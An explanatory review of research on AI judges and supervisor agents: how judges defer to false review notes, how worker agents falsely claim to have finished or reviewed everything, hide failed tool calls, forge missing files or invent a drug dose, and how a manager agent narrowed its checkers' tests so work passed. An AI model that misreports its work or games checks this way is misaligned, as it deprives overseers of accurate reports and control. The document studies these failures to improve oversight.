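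Deference accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's (the paper gives Opus's version as both 4.6 and 4.7). These shares also cover ratings of qualities such as completeness, which had no independent correct answer. In the open models, harmful flips were spread more evenly across the three types.

Three people also classified 97 flips of pass-or-fail verdicts without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to deference, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The models, also by majority, agreed with them on 74% of the flips but labeled 26 as invention, compared with the people's nine. Deference was the most common type in both sets of labels, and invention is probably rarer than the models' labels suggest.

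The deference category also includes judges that read the same evidence more harshly when they had the note. In a web-search task, an agent called a Chinese fiddle in the Metropolitan Museum a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, a kind of huqin. The judge accepted this when it didn't have the note but rejected it when it did. A reader who didn't know about the note might find either verdict reasonable.

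Judges can disregard their own findings even when they aren't given a verdict in advance. Rajasekaran's evaluator found problems and approved the work anyway. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar pattern in fact-checking, where judges ruled for one side of a claim although the evidence conflicted. In 18 of 27 such rulings by GPT-5.6 Terra and 23 of 33 by Claude Sonnet 5, the judge had listed evidence for the other side.

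### False notes of failure and of success

If these judges were simply lenient, a false note of success should mislead them more easily than a false note of failure. On four of the five datasets, the opposite happened:

| Dataset | Correct passes changed to fail | Correct fails changed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
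| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

This asymmetry is consistent with the earlier evidence of leniency, which measures something different, and could come partly from leniency itself. A judge that passes most work by default correctly fails only the runs with obvious faults, and those verdicts are hard to overturn. Its correct passes are easier to overturn because they include runs that it never examined closely.

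The note that the agent left "some" requirements unmet also makes a weaker claim than the note that it met all of them. A judge needs to find only one doubtful detail to accept the first, but has to explain away every fault it has seen to accept the second.

SWE-bench Verified is the exception, and it is the dataset closest to ordinary code review. Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they checked. The judges may have been trained on these widely published problems, and the trajectories often contain passing tests that the agent ran itself. A judge that has seen a passing test may be less likely to fail the work, and more likely to pass faulty work when a note matches the test result.

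A company can't correct for this by making its judge uniformly stricter or more lenient, because the same judge made both kinds of error, depending on what the note said.

### A judge that held firm on its own model's work

Sonnet 4.6 produced the trajectories for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Brown and colleagues note that Sonnet changed its verdicts less often than Opus on these two datasets, which would be consistent with self-preference. This is weak evidence on its own, because Sonnet changed its verdicts less often than Opus on all five datasets.

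When Sonnet's verdict was wrong and the note correctly contradicted it, Sonnet accepted the correction in 73 of 103 cases (71%) on the other three datasets, but in only 8 of 144 (6%) on the two with its own model's work. Opus accepted 58% of corrections on those two, so the tasks alone don't explain the difference.

Sonnet was therefore steadier when judging its own model's work, whether that work was right or wrong. Self-preference could explain this, but so could a repeated misreading of the problem, as with GPT-5's grading of its own code. A test with equally wrong repairs by other models, like the one Roytburg and colleagues used for short answers, could show which explanation is correct.

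### Remedies and lost corrections

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The guard line is a one-sentence instruction to the judge to reach its own conclusion because any earlier review may be unreliable. The evidence checklist makes the judge cite a specific observation for every requirement. The learned instructions are a page of advice on careful judging that the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs. In the second review, a model without tools checks the failing verdicts and overturns any that don't cite a specific fault.

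| Remedy | Correct verdicts that the note made wrong | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard line | 5% | 12% |
| Learned instructions | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Second review | 16% | 29% |

The guard line worked best and adds almost no overhead, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. The researchers stress that the remedies cut helpful changes by more than harmful ones. This is true of the guard line in percentage points, since it prevented 13 points of harm and lost 18 points of benefit. But a judge that is right about three-quarters of the time has three times as many correct verdicts to lose as wrong ones to fix. In 100 runs where the note contradicts such a judge, the note causes a net loss of about six correct verdicts. With the guard line, the net loss is less than one.

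Some of the lost corrections were also due to luck. Across the four judges, 29% of the helpful changes came from adopting the note's verdict, which happened to be right. Only a third came from a check that the judge had previously skipped, and the rest came from rereading evidence it already had.

The results may be optimistic, because the researchers wrote the guard line knowing what the false note would look like. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that a similar warning helped on one task but not on another. Their judges had no tools and saw an earlier judge's score or label. When GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages, seeing a wrong earlier label caused it to switch 10% of its correct answers to that label, compared with 4% when the prompt included a warning. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, a low earlier score lowered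 its rating by about 0.4 points, and the warning didn't reduce this effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt where possible.

### When a supervisor receives a conclusion with the evidence

A supervisor agent often receives someone else's conclusion along with the evidence. In the shop's refund case, a cheaper model might screen the worker's report first and mark it "refund verified". The experiment suggests that the supervisor may then approve the report even after querying the database and finding no refund.

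How much weight the supervisor gives the conclusion probably depends on who seems to have written it. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet to mark which kinds of error a failed run contained, after showing it a note that said all of them were present. Sonnet marked 80% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked when the note cited a domain expert, and 38% when it cited an earlier language-model judge. The headline rates come from tests that cited an expert, so they may overstate the effect of an AI reviewer's verdict. Asking Sonnet to check for the errors also had less than half the effect of confidently asserting that they were there.

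An accurate first reviewer can still be worth listening to. Opus made 287 harmful changes when the note was false and 150 helpful ones when it was true. If the reviewer is right a share *r* of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, the two effects cancel when

150 × r = 287 × (1 − r)

which gives an *r* of about 66%. A less accurate reviewer would make Opus worse. For Sonnet, the break-even point is 49%. Models often make the same mistakes, and a reviewer that shares the supervisor's errors would have to be more accurate than this to help.

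A supervisor that is told the reviewer's verdict is no longer an independent check, even where the average improves. In another part of their study, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-examine 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labeled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11% when it could. A developer could have the supervisor record its verdict before it sees the reviewer's, and send disagreements for a further check. Brown and colleagues did not test this.

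The experiments also didn't test a claim by the worker itself, since the note always came from a supposed reviewer. Any claim of success in the worker's trajectory was there both with and without the note, so the comparison can't show the effect of that claim. A supervisor might discount a worker's praise of its own work, or it might trust the praise because the worker's account is so detailed.

Sanayei and colleagues came closer to testing this by planting faults in an assistant's runs. In one group of faulty runs, the assistant's claims contradicted the state of its environment. Even with the full record of each run, Gandalf flagged these runs 27 percentage points less often than sound ones. Sauron looks up the source of each claim and uses the claim to support a verdict only if the source confirms it. It flagged the faulty runs 90 points more often than sound ones.

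## Supervisor agents reading their workers' reports

A supervisor agent may receive only a worker agent's closing report and its accompanying files. Unless it checks further, its approval is no more reliable than the report. In each of three studies of how accurately agents report unfinished work, most reports presented the work as finished or didn't mention what was missing. There is less evidence on how supervisors decide. In one simulation, supervisors that watched each run intervened in nearly every run that was heading for failure. In a real shop, a supervisor approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it denied.

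### Reviews that skipped files

The September 2026 study *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested whether agents accurately report what they have read. In each of five tasks, a coding agent had to review a folder of files and explain how it had scoped the review. The tasks were turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Nothing prevented the agents from finishing, since the tools worked and each folder fitted within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

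Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code. A program counted a file as opened if the record of the run contained even one line of text that occurs only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

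Claude Opus 4.8 compared each agent's report with the list of unopened files. It decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a full review. The researchers call the last two kinds of report misleading. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of their incomplete runs:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap left out | False claim of a full review | Misleading in total |
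|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 0.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 1.9% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 65.9% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 30.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 37.3% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 39.7% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 27.5% | 52.8% | 80.4% |

Across the twelve models, the misleading share ranged from 59% to 96%, counting both omissions and false claims. Omissions are less serious than false claims, although the prompt had asked for the scope of the review. The range is 10% to 74% if only false claims count.

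A supervisor needs to know how often a claim of a full review is true. Agents falsely claimed one in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if they reported a full review in all 366, 53% of their claims (409 of 775) were false. A similar estimate for Advani's customer-service runs is about 7%. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. In the file-review study, the researchers used large folders and scattered the evidence across files because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't describe agents' work in general.

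A Claude model assigned the labels, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate. Favoritism is unlikely to explain this, because the judge received the list of unopened files and only had to decide what the report claimed. Also, the other two Claude models, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, had higher misleading rates than Z.ai's two GLM models.

Each task contained one to four planted defects, which show the effect of leaving files unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Differences between tasks may also have affected the 58% figure. A more direct comparison is between defects whose evidence the agent had fully read and those whose evidence it had not. Agents reported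 83% of the first group and 2% of the second.

When a worker's review is poor, the supervisor has a reason to send it back only if the report is honest about what the review left out.

### Reports that combine subagents' work

In another 1,200 runs, six Claude and GPT models repeated the tasks. The instructions either required the main agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings, or told it to do all the work itself. The first arrangement resembles a supervisor reading its workers' reports, because the main agent has to state what the whole team covered.

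Delegation increased the share of runs in which the team opened every file, although the increase was not clear for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the team still missed files, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This share was higher with delegation than without it for the Claude models, and at or near 100% either way for the GPT models. More capable models in each family were no more likely to disclose a gap.

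The increase for Claude may partly reflect which runs remained incomplete. If delegation mostly helped finish reviews whose gaps the agent would otherwise have admitted, the reports from the runs still incomplete would look worse even if no agent had become less honest.

These results also don't show where the misleading statements began. A subagent may have told the main agent that it had read everything, or the main agent may have assumed so. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which the researchers quote, Anthropic acknowledges the first possibility, writing that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

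The researchers suggest two ways training could produce misleading reports, though the study tested neither. Graders may have rewarded false claims of success, or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents nearly always did what they reported, and training therefore never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI has tried to correct the problem by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

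### Failures that agents concealed

Agents can also hide an obstacle that made the task impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "upward deception", after research on employees who keep bad news from their superiors. They define it as occurring when the final report would pass as a success but the full record would not, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

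They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with one of five obstacles. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55–90% |
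| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one case, an agent searched a file for a dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". The agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

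In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing file themselves and passed it off as the real one, on average in 22% of cases when there was no download tool and in 45% when the file did not exist. A supervisor that only checked for a file with the right name would accept the forgery. To detect it, the supervisor would have to compare the contents with the source or look for the download in the record of the run.

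The required answer format also affected how often agents concealed problems. Many tasks with a broken tool or an inadequate file required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Some agents may have concealed problems because the format left no place to report them. Supervisors often require reports in a fixed format so that a program can process them. Adding a field for problems might help, though Guo and colleagues did not test this.

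An explicit instruction not to guess and to report any anomaly reduced concealment but did not eliminate it. The share of failures hidden fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 was both a judge and a tested model. It was the only model to disclose every failure when the file to download did not exist, but its rates for the broken tool, the inadequate file and the missing download tool were close to average, so it doesn't seem to have judged itself generously overall. Guo and colleagues attribute its good results to OpenAI's training against deception.

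### Accepting the report or checking the system

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared several rules for accepting an agent's work, using a live data service that spreads files across independent storage sites. Seven models each made eight attempts to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the site every three seconds, and an attempt succeeded if the file's full number of bytes appeared there within 30 seconds. Twenty-three of the 56 attempts failed.

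The researchers then repeated the test with a 35-second transfer delay, so that no attempt could meet the deadline. In another test, agents had to delete a file from every site. The table shows how many failed attempts each rule would have accepted.

| Rule for accepting the work | Copying (23 of 56 failed) | Copying with a delay (56 of 56 failed) | Deleting (16 of 56 failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it has finished | 21 | 37 | 12 |
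| No tool call or service raised an alarm | 14 | 47 | 11 |
| A judge that read the transcript approves | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One check of the system when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Relying on the agent's own report produced false completions in 21 of 56 ordinary copying attempts and 37 of 56 delayed ones. A single state check reduced these counts to 1 and 0, respectively.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided nearly all false acceptances by accepting very little. It failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions. It returned no usable verdict in 44 of the 56 deletion cases. A supervisor this strict would repeatedly send back finished work.

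In 20 of the 21 false reports of copying, the agent had checked something before it reported success. In six of them, it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. In five, it took the service's acceptance of the transfer request as proof that the file had arrived, and in four, it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file's size. In the other five, the file did arrive, but after the deadline, and a user in no hurry might not call those reports false. A worker's statement that it has verified the result is therefore weak evidence unless the supervisor can see what it checked.

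State checks can also test the wrong thing or run at the wrong time. The single check accepted nine of the 16 failed deletions. A file can disappear from the directory while one of the sites still holds its data, so a check may pass too early. Repeated checks until the deadline made no errors in this comparison, but only because the researchers used them to define the correct answer.

In a better test of repeated checking, Orzechowski and colleagues made it a condition of acceptance. If a check failed, the system waited or sent the agent back to work, depending on the likely cause. Of 112 copying attempts, half of them with the delay, 109 eventually passed, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three were openly reported as unverified. The arrangement added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two models with billing data. However, the check only counts bytes, so a corrupted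 file of the right size would pass.

Telling the agents exactly what the check required improved their work more than it improved how they reported failures. In a separate comparison, 23 of 56 copies failed without this information and eight of 56 failed with it. The agents without it reported all 23 failures as successes, and the agents with it still reported six of their eight failures as successes.

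### Supervisors that watch the run

In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), unlike in these studies, a supervisor had to decide whether a worker was going wrong. The setting was a simulation of an online retailer's back office, where worker agents calculated compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The supervisor watched each run, and before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end.

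To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the action. They carried out the supervisor's replacement and let the same worker continue from there five times. They then did the same with the worker's original action:

damage prevented = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the worker succeeds in four of five continuations after the supervisor replaces its action, and in one of five after its original action, the supervisor has prevented a 60-percentage-point drop in the success rate. Subtracting the second rate excludes the cases in which the worker would have recovered anyway.

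The test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and deducts five points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention (of 62) | Damage prevented on failing runs (points) | False alarms (of 25) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
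| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

These supervisors were not lenient. They intervened in at least 95% of the failing runs and, apart from GPT-6 Luna, in no more than 12% of the successful ones. Intervening was easier than fixing the problem, since even the supervisor with the best intervention record raised the worker's success rate by less than half. False alarms did little harm because the worker usually finished the task anyway.

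The results look much better than those of judges on customer-service conversations, but the test was easier in some ways. Canale and Soulis kept a failing run only if the worker failed the task repeatedly and seldom recovered on replay, and a successful run only if it nearly always succeeded on replay. This removed the borderline runs, which are probably the hardest to judge. The workers were also small models. The supervisors saw every step and could question an action before it happened, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done with only a closing report.

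One worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognizing Qwen's style and not flagging its runs. Supervisors do not seem to have done this. After the researchers added six successful runs by other workers, supervisors raised false alarms on 18% of Qwen's successes and 8% of the others'.

A model that explained past failures well was not always as good at preventing them, so a company that chooses its supervisor on that basis could choose badly. In another test on the same 62 failing runs, models saw the complete record, learned that the run had failed, and chose one action to change. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points in that test but by only 30.6 when it supervised live. It tended to step in early and make the worker read a document, which left the worker free to repeat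 the mistake later. Three other models took both tests and showed no clear difference between the two.

### A chief executive that approved most requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a supervisor agent in a small, real shop in the company's offices. A Claude agent called Claudius ran the shop and had lost money by giving discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

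Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of those it decided. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. The shop's finances improved, but it had also received better tools and newer models. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have begun to make money despite Seymour Cash.

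A high approval rate doesn't prove a leniency bias, because Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved approval, and some refunds were presumably fair. The customers were also mostly Anthropic employees, some of whom were trying to trick the agents. Claudius was asking permission to act, which differs from reporting finished work.

Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. For example, both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. If so, a supervisor built on another company's model might have approved just as many requests. The shop never tried one, so its experience can't separate the two explanations.

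Requiring Claudius to follow a procedure worked better than putting a manager over it. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic.

### A manager that narrowed the checks

Some systems require work to be checked before a supervisor can accept it. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system in which a manager agent directs a worker that translates programs into another programming language. When the worker reports that it has finished, a validator agent runs the tests and a reviewer agent inspects the code. A simple program prevents the manager from skipping either step. Every agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

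Reboot's translations of six programs all passed every test available to the system, but they passed between 62% and 92% of the tests the researchers had kept hidden. Even when the checks work as intended, approval is a poor guide to anything the tests don't cover.

Reboot normally translates a program in stages, starting with a version that has few features. Wang and colleagues also tried translating each program in one step. On the largest program, the worker first made its translation run the original program. The system caught this, but the manager later declared the task too complex and gave up. When the researchers tried again without the option of giving up, the manager told the validator and reviewer to check only the tests that were already passing.

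Both checks took place, so the manager met the formal requirement, but the translation passed only 50 of 83 tests. A new manager then repeated the process as a safeguard and narrowed the checks in the same way. This happened with one program in an experimental version of the system, but it shows a weakness in letting a supervisor decide what its checkers examine. Orzechowski and colleagues avoid this problem by having an operator set the success conditions before the agent starts.

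### Shared models and displayed names

Judges often favor answers from related models, and a supervisor might do the same with its workers. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that the model identity shown for a worker can affect which workers a supervisor trusts.

*ReplayRCA* offers some evidence on whether sharing a model with a worker makes a supervisor too trusting, though Canale and Soulis did not design it for this purpose. Of the 62 failing runs, 41 came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 11 from Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10 from GPT-6 Luna, and all three models also served as supervisors. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna intervened in all 62 runs, including those by their own models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 intervened in 61. Sharing a model therefore didn't stop them from intervening. A smaller bias could still exist, but it would be hard to detect here because nearly every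 supervisor intervened in nearly every failing run.

### Human supervisors

Human supervisors become more lenient when their ratings have consequences. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings that would affect decisions such as pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories. It was 0.40 when supervisors rated subordinates and 0.09 when subordinates rated supervisors. Some of these comparisons are tentative, since only six of the studies took place in laboratories. Managers' motives for leniency may have no equivalent in a model, but the gap between workplaces and laboratories is a reason to be cautious about experiments on model judges in which nothing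 depends on the verdict. Researchers could test for a similar effect by having models judge the same reports with and without a statement that approval will release a payment.

### From judge experiments to supervisors

Researchers have tested some of the links between these experiments and a working supervisor directly. Others are inferences from how judges behave.

| Claim about supervisors and workers | Basis | Status |
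|---|---|---|
| Workers' reports often hide unfinished work | File reviews and tasks with obstacles | Tested, on tasks chosen to make this likely |
| A state check catches false reports | Copying and deleting files | Tested; one check worked for copying but often failed for deletion |
| A supervisor that sees the whole run can stop failures | Simulated back office | Tested, without borderline runs |
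| A supervisor repeats its workers' false claims | File reviews with subagents | Partly tested; the origin of the claims is unknown |
| A supervisor favors workers that share its model | Judges of answers and code | Inferred; the back-office runs show no large effect |
| A polished report makes approval more likely | Judges of answers and code | Inferred |
| A supervisor trusts a worker's claim over its own findings | Tool-using judges that deferred to a false note from a supposed expert | Inferred; the note did not come from the worker |

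The file-review runs could support a more direct test of how supervisors judge reports, because a program has already checked which files each agent opened. Researchers could give supervisors the 409 reports that falsely claimed a full review, mixed with reports from the 366 runs in which the agent opened every file. Some supervisors would see only the report, some would also see the trajectory, and some could search the trajectory with tools. A supervisor's success recall would be the share of true reports it accepted, and its failure recall would be the share of false reports it rejected. Repeating the test with supervisors from several developers would show whether a supervisor is more likely to accept a false report from a worker that runs on the same model.

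## An ordering agent's quality gate, and what an approval is worth

The judge model may not be at fault when a system approves all of its agents' work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. In later tests the judge often noted problems, but its scores had no effect on the gate. If a gate does act on the judge's verdict, a supervisor can calculate how informative an approval is.

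### A gate that failed no conversations

The agent, made by the company Lumivate, takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. A program generated the test conversations, most of which had five to nine customer turns. A judge then passed or failed each conversation on three qualities: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized the service. The judge could also note suspected bugs.

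The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule. It could therefore pass a conversation no matter how badly the judge scored it.

In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate again failed no conversations. A keyword search found that 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. The judge had filed 113 of these under brand voice. The rubric had no better category. It also did not cover half of the 30 recurring problems that people had found in the agent's work, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling an allergy. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through and then confirmed the order. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy before placing the order. The judge also filed this kind of case under brand voice.

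In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had failed 121, every time because the agent returned no response. The approval rate then rose from 68% to 100% because the agent stopped hanging, a change that someone comparing only the two rates could mistake for leniency in the judge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge detected most of the defects and that the system discarded its findings. How the gate works supports the claim that findings were discarded, but it is less certain that the judge detected most of the defects, because nobody checked how many of its 125 notes were correct. Two people independently reviewed 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%), whereas the judge had written notes on 57% of conversations. A gate that acted on those notes might have blocked a lot of good work.

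The study is small, and its authors were examining their own product. They tested it for one brand, in generated conversations that overrepresent difficult orders. The count of 23 defects comes from one analyst's review. The gate caught none of them, but its true rate of catching such defects could still be as high as about 14%. The paper also reports that the gate caught two of nine recurring problems in another batch of conversations. The numbering of those conversations suggests they were part of the same 100 that the gate passed, so the two catches probably came from the log of the judge's scores.

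An approval record alone would not reveal a gate like this. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a similar point in *The Responsibility Vacuum* about people who approve agents' code. The system records the same approval whether the reviewer inspected the code or only saw that the automated checks had passed. The paper is a conceptual argument without data, but it includes a plausible sketch of a program that coordinates agents. The program doesn't test the work and treats a task as complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the agent has confirmed twice.

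### What one approval is worth

Suppose that 30% of a worker agent's reports falsely claim success and that a supervisor approves or rejects each report. The 30% is illustrative and lies between the estimates of about 7% for customer-service agents' claims and 53% for claims to have reviewed a whole folder. Sun and colleagues measured the recalls below in tests of computer-use agents.

Of 10,000 reports, 7,000 are true and 3,000 are false. GPT-4o had a success recall of 96.8% and a failure recall of 69.0%, so it would approve

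7,000 × 0.968 = 6,776 true reports

3,000 × (1 − 0.690) = 930 false reports

That makes 7,706 approvals, of which 930, or 12.1%, are false. The same steps give these results for other rates:

| Rates used | Success recall | Failure recall | True reports approved | False reports approved | Share of approvals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full set | 96.8% | 69.0% | 6,776 | 930 | 12.1% |
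| Claude Opus 4.8, full set | 91.1% | 88.9% | 6,377 | 333 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.2, full set | 73.0% | 92.2% | 5,110 | 234 | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, hard set | 90.7% | 17.2% | 6,349 | 2,484 | 28.1% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o's approval is almost no evidence that a report is true. The share of false reports falls only from 30% before review to 28.1% among those it approves. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates on the same cases, it would fall to 15.7%.

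Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes the calculation in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after approval = odds before approval × success recall ÷ (1 − failure recall)

The odds, meaning the number of true reports for each false one, start at 7 to 3, or about 2.3. GPT-4o's approval multiplies them by 0.968 ÷ 0.310, or about 3.1, which raises them to 7.3. Claude Opus 4.8's approval multiplies them by 8.2. On the hard set, GPT-4o's approval multiplies them by only 1.1. A judge that approves everything multiplies them by 1, so its approval is no evidence that a report is true.

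The formula also shows why failure recall matters more than success recall to someone relying on an approval. If GPT-4o accepted every true report, its success recall would rise by 3.2 percentage points, but its multiplier would rise only from 3.12 to 3.23. The same gain in failure recall would raise the multiplier to 3.48.

GPT-5.2's approval is the most reliable of the four, but GPT-5.2 also rejects 1,890 true reports. Of the work it sends back, 41% is sound, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 4.8. If sending work back takes little time or money, a team might still prefer the stricter judge.

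An approval's reliability also depends on the share of reports that were false before review. At GPT-4o's full-set rates, 2.4% of approved reports would be false if that share were 7%, and more than a quarter would be false if it were 53%.

These examples may be too favorable to the judges, because the failure recalls cover all failed runs, and a report that falsely claims success is probably harder to catch than the average failure. GPT-4o's true figure could therefore be between 12.1% and 28.1%.

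### Adding a second approval

A company might send every approved report to a second judge and accept only reports that both approve. Suppose both have GPT-4o's full-set rates and their errors are independent, so that a false report that passes the first judge is no more likely than any other false report to pass the second. Then

7,000 × 0.968 × 0.968 = 6,559 true reports pass both

3,000 × 0.310 × 0.310 = 288 false reports pass both

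and 4.2% of the accepted reports are false, compared with 12.1% after one approval. If the judges make exactly the same errors, however, the second approves everything that the first approved. The share stays at 12.1%, and the company has paid for two reviews.

Real judges fall in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

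Applying that correlation to the example gives a rough middle value. The share of false reports that pass both judges becomes

0.310² + 0.56 × 0.310 × 0.690 = 0.216

About 648 false reports and 6,681 true ones would pass, so 8.8% of the accepted reports would be false. The second approval would provide less than half the improvement expected from an independent one. This estimate combines a correlation from one task with recalls from another, so the exact figure means little.

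Choosing the second judge from another developer may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models picked the right answer just 66% of the time, so using one as the second judge would reject a lot of good work.

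Even unanimous approval by a large panel can be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The models are also older than those Hossain and colleagues tested.

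A second layer that sees the first one's verdict is probably less independent still, because it may simply adopt that verdict.

### Judging the same work again

A worker agent whose report is rejected might submit it again unchanged. If the supervisor judges each submission afresh and independently, a false report has another chance to pass each time. With a failure recall of 69%, the probability that failed work passes at least once in up to three judgments is

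1 − 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.67

A judge that catches 69% of failures on the first attempt therefore lets 67% of them through by the third. Nearly all the true reports also pass, and 22% of approved reports are false, compared with 12.1% when the judge evaluates each report only once.

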